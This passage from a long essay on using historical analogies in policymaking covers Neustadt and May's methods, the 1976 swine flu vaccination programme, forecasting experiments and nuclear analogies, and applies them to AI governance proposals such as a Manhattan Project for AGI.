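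People can also draw up the list to suit a conclusion they have already reached. In June 1965, McGeorge Bundy wrote a White House memorandum on whether France's defeat in Vietnam was a useful analogy, and it was largely a list of differences. He compared the United States in 1965 with France in 1954, when the French had half a million troops in the field and the war was unpopular at home. The review points out that a fairer comparison was with France in 1950 or 1951, before its heavy losses, and that Bundy could have asked how America would look by 1968. One remedy is to have a supporter and an opponent of the policy each make a list.

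The staff member should look for other analogies, including concealed ones. Daily Kos' *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* (2015), a reader's summary of the book, gives the example of Carter's advisers, who believed that a new president can get almost anything done in his first hundred days. They regarded this as a rule of politics, but it was an unexamined comparison with earlier presidents. The phrase "AI race" is a concealed analogy of the same kind.

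Searching for more cases also guards against selection errors. For instance, Graham Allison and his colleagues at Harvard collected 16 cases in which a rising power challenged an established one, and counted 12 that ended in war. Other scholars can dispute which cases belong on such a list, which is harder when someone offers only a single case.

After reviewing the analogies, the staff member draws up a timeline of the issue, going back as far as is practical and marking the moments when people fought over policy. Next, they ask who, what, when and where, and then how and why, before anyone discusses options.

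Two further questions test the assumptions behind each option. The first is what odds a person would accept in a bet that an assumption is true, and why. The second is what new fact would change that person's mind. Neustadt and May called the second "Alexander's question", after a doctor who put it to a government committee in 1976 and got no answer.

The last step, "placement", means considering the people and organisations involved in light of the events they have lived through. Frances Perkins and Mary Anderson did not get on, although both were women working on labour policy under Franklin Roosevelt. Their backgrounds help explain this, since Perkins was upper class and Anderson was not. An agency's history is useful in the same way. The Central Intelligence Agency began as several separate groups and stayed united mainly in name, so one part might not know what another was doing. Former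 students told Neustadt and May that they found the histories of organisations the most useful step.

### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 many recruits fell ill at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight march and died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified the virus in four of the men, including the one who died, as swine flu. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the health secretary who inherited the problem, uses files and interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

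The four men seemed to have caught the virus from other people, which nobody had reported on that scale since the 1920s. People under 50 probably had no antibodies to it. Scientists also believed that a virus of this type had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed some 20 million people worldwide and 500,000 in the United States. The *New York Times* had just printed an article by the virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who warned that pandemics came every eleven years and that another was due soon. He relied on three dates, 1946, 1957 and 1968.

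Doctors counted 13 sick men at Fort Dix, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. Searches of the rest of New Jersey, other Army camps and foreign countries found no further spread between people.

On 10 March the CDC's committee of vaccine advisers met. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent, but none gave a figure aloud. Few expected another 1918, because doctors now had antibiotics and the virus had been mild when last seen in the 1920s. The committee agreed that manufacturers should start making vaccine for everyone.

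Russell Alexander, of the University of Washington's school of public health, asked at what point, in the spread of the disease and in their own preparations, officials would store the vaccine instead of injecting it. David Sencer, the CDC's director, was chairing the meeting and did not take up the question. His staff had already rejected storage because a vaccine takes two weeks to work, while air travellers could carry flu across the country in days. This was a serious objection to waiting, but it did not establish what evidence would count against the plan.

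Each new description then made the danger sound greater. In a memorandum of 13 March, Sencer called a pandemic a "strong possibility" and mentioned the deaths of 1918. Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, asked how probable it was and was told "unknown". That day he wrote to the budget director that the 1918 virus would return and that, according to projections, it would kill a million Americans. A committee member who saw a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic, and a 2 per cent chance that it would be as deadly as 1918 if it occurred, should have put the chance of the disaster Mathews described at 1 in 2,500. Even if both chances were 20 per cent, the result would be only 1 in 25.

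Officials knew about the 1918 flu from family stories as much as from science. When Mathews's staff first heard about the outbreak, their meeting turned into an exchange of stories about that year. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, had heard ghastly ones from his father, a doctor. Mathews gave President Ford a new book on the subject.

On 24 March Ford called leading scientists to the White House, including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone with private doubts. Nobody voiced any, though Neustadt and Fineberg found one expert who later wished he had. Alexander was not invited. Ford then announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

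The programme nearly collapsed that summer because insurers would not cover the manufacturers. Congress rescued it in August by letting people sue the government instead, although by then the world had gone six months without a case. Vaccinations began on 1 October. By 16 December more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Officials then suspended the programme because of evidence linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse and sometimes kill. The epidemic never came, and that autumn doctors found one swine flu case, in Missouri, that they could not trace directly to pigs.

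A small chance of a million deaths can justify spending a lot of money, even if the decision looks foolish in hindsight. Neustadt and Fineberg don't object to making the vaccine, but they criticize Sencer for tying that decision to the decision to inject the whole country. Manufacturers needed an answer within two weeks so that they could order the eggs in which they grew the vaccine, but the decision about injections could have waited.

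In the closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg put Alexander's question in a general form: "Which evidence would make us alter course to what?" In March, one answer might have been to start injections after a second outbreak of a certain size. Each month without a case would then have been a reason to keep the vaccine in storage. Ford had set no such condition, so he had no grounds for reconsidering in July. They would also have liked the experts to state odds, but Sencer and Cooper were proud of having refused. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend Alexander's question as the next best thing for experts who dislike numbers.

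Mathews gave them a reason to doubt that odds would have helped. He said that no politician could face the voters after an epidemic and explain that a 2 or 5 per cent chance had seemed too low to bother with. A federal health official had likewise imagined people saying of a stored vaccine that "they put it in the refrigerator". If any chance above zero forces a government to act, it doesn't matter whether experts say 2 per cent or 20. A condition announced in advance might have given Ford some protection, because he could have told the public in March what he was waiting for.

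### Checking the record

The swine flu officials could have made a good list of likenesses and differences, since the basic facts about 1918 were available. Often the facts are unavailable, or the version people know is wrong. An aide who compares today's AI companies with the wartime bomb project, and knows only the popular version of the project's history, will put "a rival close behind" at the top of the likenesses. The list will then make a mistake about the historical record look like the result of careful analysis.

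Neustadt and May's steps do not reliably catch errors in how a past event is remembered. Donato and Garzon both describe the sorting into known, unclear and presumed as a way to clarify the present situation. The timeline covers the history of the current issue, which would have been enough for the troops in Cuba, but not the history of a separate event used for comparison. Neustadt and May's own account of Kennedy's handling of the missile crisis, their favourite example of good practice, relied on an incomplete record because they published it three years before Sorensen's admission about the missile trade.

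Gavin (2021), in *Revise!*, observes that people carry "stylized narratives" of the past and think them beyond dispute. The *Applied History Project* at Harvard's Belfer Center says applied history depends on mainstream history as engineering depends on physics. An engineer can look up the strength of steel in a table, but an official has no such table for the causes of the Japanese surrender. The routine therefore needs one more step, before the list of likenesses and differences, that asks four questions about the source case.

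1. *Who wrote the account, and what did they want from it?* Participants' memoirs and official histories need a second source, preferably one by somebody with no reputation to protect.
2. *What was secret at the time, and has it come out since?* An account written before the archives opened may leave out the decisive fact.
3. *What do historians still dispute?* If they disagree about something the argument needs, it goes under Unclear.
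4. *Has anyone shown that the stated cause produced the outcome?* This means asking what would probably have happened without it, and whether the same cause was present in cases that turned out differently.

The last question would have been useful in 1976. Sencer recalled a committee member summing up the evidence by saying that "always before when a new strain was found there was a subsequent pandemic". "Always" meant two cases, since the change in the virus that worried the committee had happened twice in recent memory, in 1957 and 1968. If other new strains had infected a few hundred people and died out, doctors would probably never have noticed, because few of them sent samples to a laboratory. Fort Dix became the first well-documented case of a new strain dying out because the Army happened to test its recruits.

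Checking the record takes time, and Sencer gave the White House two weeks. But people arguing about AI reuse the same dozen or so cases, so someone could check those in advance and keep the results on file. Allison and Niall Ferguson have proposed a Council of Historical Advisers for the White House, which could do this work, though its members would have their own favourite cases. The staff member needs to check only what the argument depends on, which also saves time.

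A file like this would need updating as interpretations of the history change. Gavin notes that May, writing just after Vietnam, found it surprising that Truman decided to fight in Korea at all. In 2021 Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued that the mistake came a year before that decision, when the United States withdrew most of its troops from South Korea and left too few to deter an attack. The two accounts lead to opposite advice about stationing troops abroad.

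### A Manhattan Project for AI, step by step

Suppose a congressional aide has to advise on the U.S.-China Commission's recommendation that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The table shows how the aide might fill in each step, with invented odds for illustration.

| Step | Entries | Effect on the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Story | American companies built the leading models with private money. In 2017 China said it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2024 the commission proposed a state programme. | Ask what the companies cannot or will not do without public money. |
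| Known, unclear, presumed | Known: companies in both countries make capable models. Unclear: whether China's government is making an all-out effort to reach AGI first. Presumed: whoever gets there first gains a lasting advantage. | Find out about the Chinese effort before joining a race. |
| Record check | Authors: the Army and former officials shaped the first histories. Secrecy: it hid much of the engineering. Dispute: how far the bomb brought about Japan's surrender. Cause: money and priority did speed up the work, but Germany was not close behind. | Keep the case for concentrated funding. Stop citing 1945 as proof that a race justifies it. |
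| Likenesses | Huge cost. Scarce equipment or materials. Scientists who warn of disaster. | Long contracts may make sense. |
| Differences | Private companies already have the technology. A thief can copy a finished model. No single test marks the end. Nobody can calculate the risk of losing control. | Add money for security and for research on control. Define the goal. |
| Timeline | Germany gave up on an all-out effort in 1942. The Allies found out in late 1944 and carried on. | Set dates for new intelligence reports, and name who must respond to them. |
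| Odds | 80 per cent that the money would speed up AGI. 40 per cent that China is making an all-out effort. 50 per cent that being first brings a lasting advantage. | Do not rest the whole programme on the race. |
| Alexander's question | Good evidence of an all-out Chinese effort: release emergency funds. No such evidence after a year: keep them in reserve. A serious loss of control in testing: stop training larger models. | Write these conditions into the law. |
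| People and organisations | The commission's job is to report on China. AI companies would receive the contracts. | Get a second opinion from people with no stake in the answer. |

The case for a race depends on all three assumptions under "Odds". If they are independent, the case has a 16 per cent chance of being sound by the aide's figures. A colleague who put them at 90, 80 and 80 per cent would get 58 per cent. The aide and the colleague nearly agree about the money and disagree most about China, so they would learn more from an intelligence briefing than from another argument about Los Alamos.

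After working through the table, the aide would probably split the commission's request in two, much as Neustadt and Fineberg wanted to separate making the vaccine from injecting it. Congress could pay now for computing power at public laboratories, better protection against theft and research on controlling AI systems, all of which would be useful whether or not China is racing. The Pentagon's top priority rating and the emergency money for AGI would wait for good evidence of an all-out Chinese effort.

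A supporter of the original plan could object, as Sencer's staff did, that by the time the evidence arrives it will be too late to act. Whether that is true depends on how long a crash programme would take to start. Congress could shorten the delay by choosing sites and drafting contracts in advance, though it might still lose months that mattered. An aide who believed the evidence of an all-out Chinese effort was already strong could recommend the emergency money now, but would have to show Congress that evidence.

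## Whether the procedures work, and whether accuracy matters

Filling in a table like the aide's takes hours, and the aide might have reached the same recommendation without it. To find out whether the work improves judgement, researchers have to compare people who do it with people who don't, on questions that have a definite answer, and very few have tried.

### Eight disputes in disguise

*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) starts from a suspicion that people stop looking for analogies once they find one that supports what they already expect. In one of its examples, US environmental officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after comparing the site only with Milford Haven in Wales. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

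They tested a remedy on eight real disputes, disguising those that experts might have recognised. In one, a country threatened to bomb its upstream neighbour's new dam. In another, artists occupied a gallery to demand money from their government. Experts on conflict or forecasting chose one of three to six possible outcomes for each dispute, so random guesses would have been right 28 per cent of the time.

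Some of the experts simply made a prediction. Green and Armstrong asked others to describe as many similar cases as they could, list the similarities and differences, rate each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and say which possible outcome of the dispute each case matched. The researchers used the outcome matched by the highest-scoring case as the forecast, regardless of what the expert expected. The table gives the share of correct forecasts, averaged over the eight disputes.

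| Source of the forecast | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided experts | 106 | 32% |
| All experts using the method | 97 | 46% |
| Those with one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Those with two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Those with two or more, and direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Experts did worse when they overruled their own analogies. This happened 22 times, and they were right in 25 per cent of those cases, while the outcomes their analogies implied were right in 45 per cent. Discussing the disputes with colleagues didn't help, and specialists with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest. Knowing the earlier case at first hand or through someone close did seem to help, as those forecasts were right 49 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent when the expert knew the case only from other people's accounts.

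People who argue about AI mostly know the Manhattan Project and the IAEA from other people's accounts, so the 60 per cent figure is a poor guide to how well they would do. These results suggest that a legislator should also ask people who have spent years licensing drugs or inspecting aircraft, and ask each of them for several cases.

The evidence is thin, though. The 60 per cent figure rests on only 23 forecasts, so it could be off by about 20 percentage points either way. Green and Armstrong did not assign the experts to groups at random, and fewer people returned the longer questionnaire, so those who did may have been more diligent. But experts who did the longer task and couldn't think of an analogy were right only 34 per cent of the time, so diligence alone doesn't explain the result. Those experts may have known less, however, and people who can name several similar cases may be better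 forecasters with or without the method.

The disputes also had a short list of possible endings, unlike a treaty on AI. Green and Armstrong used the experts' analogies as the experts remembered them, and suggested testing whether checking the facts of well-documented cases would make the forecasts more accurate. Their experiment is therefore some evidence for comparing several cases, but none for or against checking the facts.

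### Whether officials can learn

Khong doubted that training would help much. In his account, officials misuse history because of how people store and recall information, so even after a warning they would keep choosing cases for superficial reasons and keep believing in them. George Ball's experience supports this view. In October 1964 Ball wrote his colleagues a memorandum listing differences between Korea and Vietnam, including South Korea's stable government and the United Nations mandate behind its defence. This was much of what Neustadt and May would later recommend, but his colleagues kept using the comparison.

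Khong still offers some advice. Chatham House's *International relations* (2022) summarises an article in which he set out four things to avoid when learning from history and asked whether policymakers were aware of them. But being aware of these mistakes may not stop officials from making them.

Some biases do respond to training. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, but two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. That is a surprisingly large effect for such brief training, and it counts against the view that experienced officials cannot change how they think. However, the training dealt with uncertainty, not analogies. It might help the aide judge more accurately how likely each assumption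 is to be true, but there is no reason to think it would change which war or treaty came to mind.

Neustadt and May offered weaker evidence for their own procedure. Their former students told them which steps had been useful at work, but nobody compared the students' decisions with those of similar officials who had not taken the course.

Procedures also do little for people who have already made up their minds. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* argues that people who use historical analogies typically start out as motivated reasoners. The introduction to a Brookings book on history and policy (2016) describes a possible example. In 2009, while President Obama was deciding whether to send more troops to Afghanistan, he and other sceptics in the White House read Gordon Goldstein's *Lessons in Disaster*, on the folly of gradual escalation in Vietnam. Pentagon officials preferred Lewis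 Sorley's *A Better War*, which argued that the American military had been winning in Vietnam by the early 1970s. Each group read a serious book about the war that suited its position.

No published study has tested any of these procedures on AI policy. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) reports the proceedings of a conference on using history and foresight for AI policy, not a controlled test. Such a test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign officials to three groups and ask them to forecast events that will be settled within a year, such as whether a particular AI bill will pass. The first group would forecast unaided, the second would compare several historical cases, and the third would do the same after reading a historian's corrections to each case. If the third group did better than the second, accuracy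 would have been worth the effort, at least for forecasts of that kind.

### Several cases instead of one

Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a small team on a new school curriculum in Israel. The members predicted that they would need 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member to think of similar projects. The man recalled that about 40 per cent of the teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Their own project took eight years.

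This worked because the man knew of many curriculum projects. Anyone who wants a base rate for AI has far fewer technologies to draw on, and they differ from one another in ways that matter. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2024) compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments had handled them, and partly because they were so different. The first reason brings the selection errors of the public debate into the study. For example, he left out aviation and medicines, where regulators have long experience of testing products before the public uses them.

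His account of encryption, which comes up less often in the AI debate than the other three, shows what a wider search can add. Until the 1970s encryption in the United States was largely a government matter. Then publicly funded academics invented public key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to stop the funding. After a public dispute it began talking to universities, and they agreed on a limited review of research. That agreement broke down as banks and online shops came to need encryption. The government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export until the late 1990s, by which time American firms had lost sales to foreign competitors. Some companies had built deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption into their products,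 and security researchers were still finding the resulting flaws decades later.

Vermeer concludes that governments should be wary of any AI policy that depends on controlling software or a model's trained parameters. That caution seems fair, because it rests on well-documented failures. He does get one detail wrong when he writes that the NSA warned an engineers' institute that a symposium on cryptography would break export rules. The warning came from Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who wrote as a private member of the institute, and the agency said he had acted on his own. The mistake makes the NSA look more aggressive than the evidence shows, but Vermeer's conclusion does not depend on it.

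Other errors in the study matter more. Vermeer treats Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons as a straightforward prediction and counts its failure to come true among the "unequivocal successes" of nuclear governance. He also credits the Asilomar moratorium to the biologists' shared norms and hardly mentions that the National Institutes of Health could withhold their grants. Comparing four historical cases can be as misleading as using one if the comparison relies on popular versions of them.

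Even with perfect histories, four cases would not be enough to show which features of a technology make a policy work. Vermeer's table records whether each technology is risky, has both military and civilian uses, is hard for newcomers to develop, and involves something physical that governments can control. These four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, and he has at most one case of each combination.

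Vermeer recommends borrowing from nuclear governance if AI turns out to be dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, and from internet governance if it poses little risk. If AI is dangerous but cheap, he suggests something closer to the governance of genetic engineering. Yet in his table, dangerous AI that anyone could build on ordinary computers would match encryption on all four features and genetic engineering on only two. He seems to choose genetic engineering because its governance worked, even though encryption is the closer match. That is a sensible way to look for ideas, but encryption is probably a better guide to what would happen.

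### What survives a false history

People use historical cases for more than predicting what a policy would do, which is the use this discussion has assumed so far. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the political scientist Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that researchers also draw on this history for concepts for analysing rivalry between states, warnings about what to avoid, and examples of bold proposals that make similar ones for AI easier to discuss. Hatz argues that none of these uses requires AI to be very similar to nuclear technology, so listing the differences often doesn't undermine them.

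She is right about similarity, but accuracy is a separate matter, and the three uses depend on it to different degrees.

A concept can still be useful when the history behind it is false. Stafford and colleagues, in a study Hatz reviewed, built a mathematical model that combines the dangers of an arms race with features of patent races. In their model, spending on safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. This result follows from the model's assumptions, and would still follow if everything people believed about the Cold War were wrong. Similarly, Tegmark can ask AI companies for a "Compton constant" even though Compton may never have set a limit of three in a million. But a false history provides no evidence that a concept works in practice. People can define mutual deterrence without knowing why the United States and the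 Soviet Union avoided direct war, but the definition alone doesn't justify recommending it for AI.

A past failure supports a warning only if it happened for the reason given. Ord's warning that a secret AI project would leak meets this condition, because Soviet spies did steal the plans for the bomb. The lesson that Boudreaux and colleagues draw from the Baruch Plan, that rivals will reject an agreement that locks in one country's lead, is less secure, because the plan failed for so many other reasons. The advice may still be good, but its supporters would need other evidence for it.

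Hatz also treats researchers' findings that a nuclear policy would not work for AI as useful cautions. In several of the studies she reviewed, researchers reach this conclusion about the IAEA, partly because governments disagree about the dangers of AI, whereas they supposedly agreed about the dangers of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. She repeats the contrast with the "unified response" to the bombing without questioning it. But governments were not united, as the failure of the Baruch Plan shows, and they founded the IAEA anyway. The lack of consensus today is therefore a weaker objection to an AI agency than these researchers think.

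A historical analogy needs only a little accuracy to support a bold proposal. Oppenheimer's group proposed that an international body should own the world's uranium, and someone who wants an international body to control AI chips can cite this to show that serious people have considered such ideas. The proposal's failure doesn't matter for this purpose, but how seriously governments took it does. Hatz mentions that the physicist Niels Bohr suggested international control to Churchill and Roosevelt during the war. In September 1944 the two leaders rejected the idea and agreed to look into Bohr's activities, in case he leaked information to the Russians. His example shows that a respected scientist could raise the idea, but that leaders could receive it badly.

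Hatz's review describes how researchers use nuclear history and was not designed to measure whether AI policy improves as a result. She also includes only studies that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case, so researchers who considered the case and found it useless are less likely to appear.

### Tooze and the argument from novelty

Accurate precedents would still be a poor guide if AI were unlike anything that came before it. In October 2026 Tooze argued that people who feel uncertain reach for historical stories with a reassuring end, which they usually leave unspoken. In these stories, fascism lost, the superpowers managed the arms race, and the West won the Cold War. He doubts that people would invoke the stories so lightly if they ended in a nightmare, and notes that people talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He thinks the danger is that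 people underestimate how new their situation is.

He finds AI's dependence on Wall Street, including risky corporate bonds, its most unusual feature. He cites a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb project would not have caused a stock market crash. Stopping AI development might cause one, which gives governments a reason to hesitate that Roosevelt did not have.

The claim about reassurance fits Wright's speech in Los Alamos better than the debate as a whole. Tallarita studied the same project and concluded that people are extremely likely to build superintelligence if they can. Analogies with Munich, perhaps the most common, refer to events that ended in a world war.

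The point about finance is stronger, but Tooze arrives at it by comparing AI with the Manhattan Project. Without that contrast, private investment in a new technology would be unremarkable. British investors funded the railway boom of the 1840s and American investors funded the telecommunications boom of the 1990s, and both booms ended in a crash. The nuclear arms race also produced private profit. In his *Financial Times* column, Tooze cites an estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on it between 1940 and 1996, and says that contractors who received much of the money did their best to keep Washington alarmed. It looks new for investors to expect to profit from a technology that some of its own makers consider a threat to humanity, and nobody could identify that combination without knowing about both the railways and the bomb.

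The sense of facing something new also has precedents. According to RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the founders of the nuclear order were as uncertain about the future of nuclear energy as policymakers now are about AI. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* makes the practical objection that giving up historical analogies without a replacement would be foolish. Tooze has no obvious replacement, and he too explains AI by comparing it with something familiar. He describes the present as *Dr Strangelove* mixed with Gordon Gekko, the financier in *Wall Street*, and a dash of *The Big Short*.

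Someone who took his argument seriously would look for different source cases. A legislator might learn from the railway boom or the history of banking regulation, but not from the Manhattan Project, what happens when a government restrains an industry that share prices depend on.
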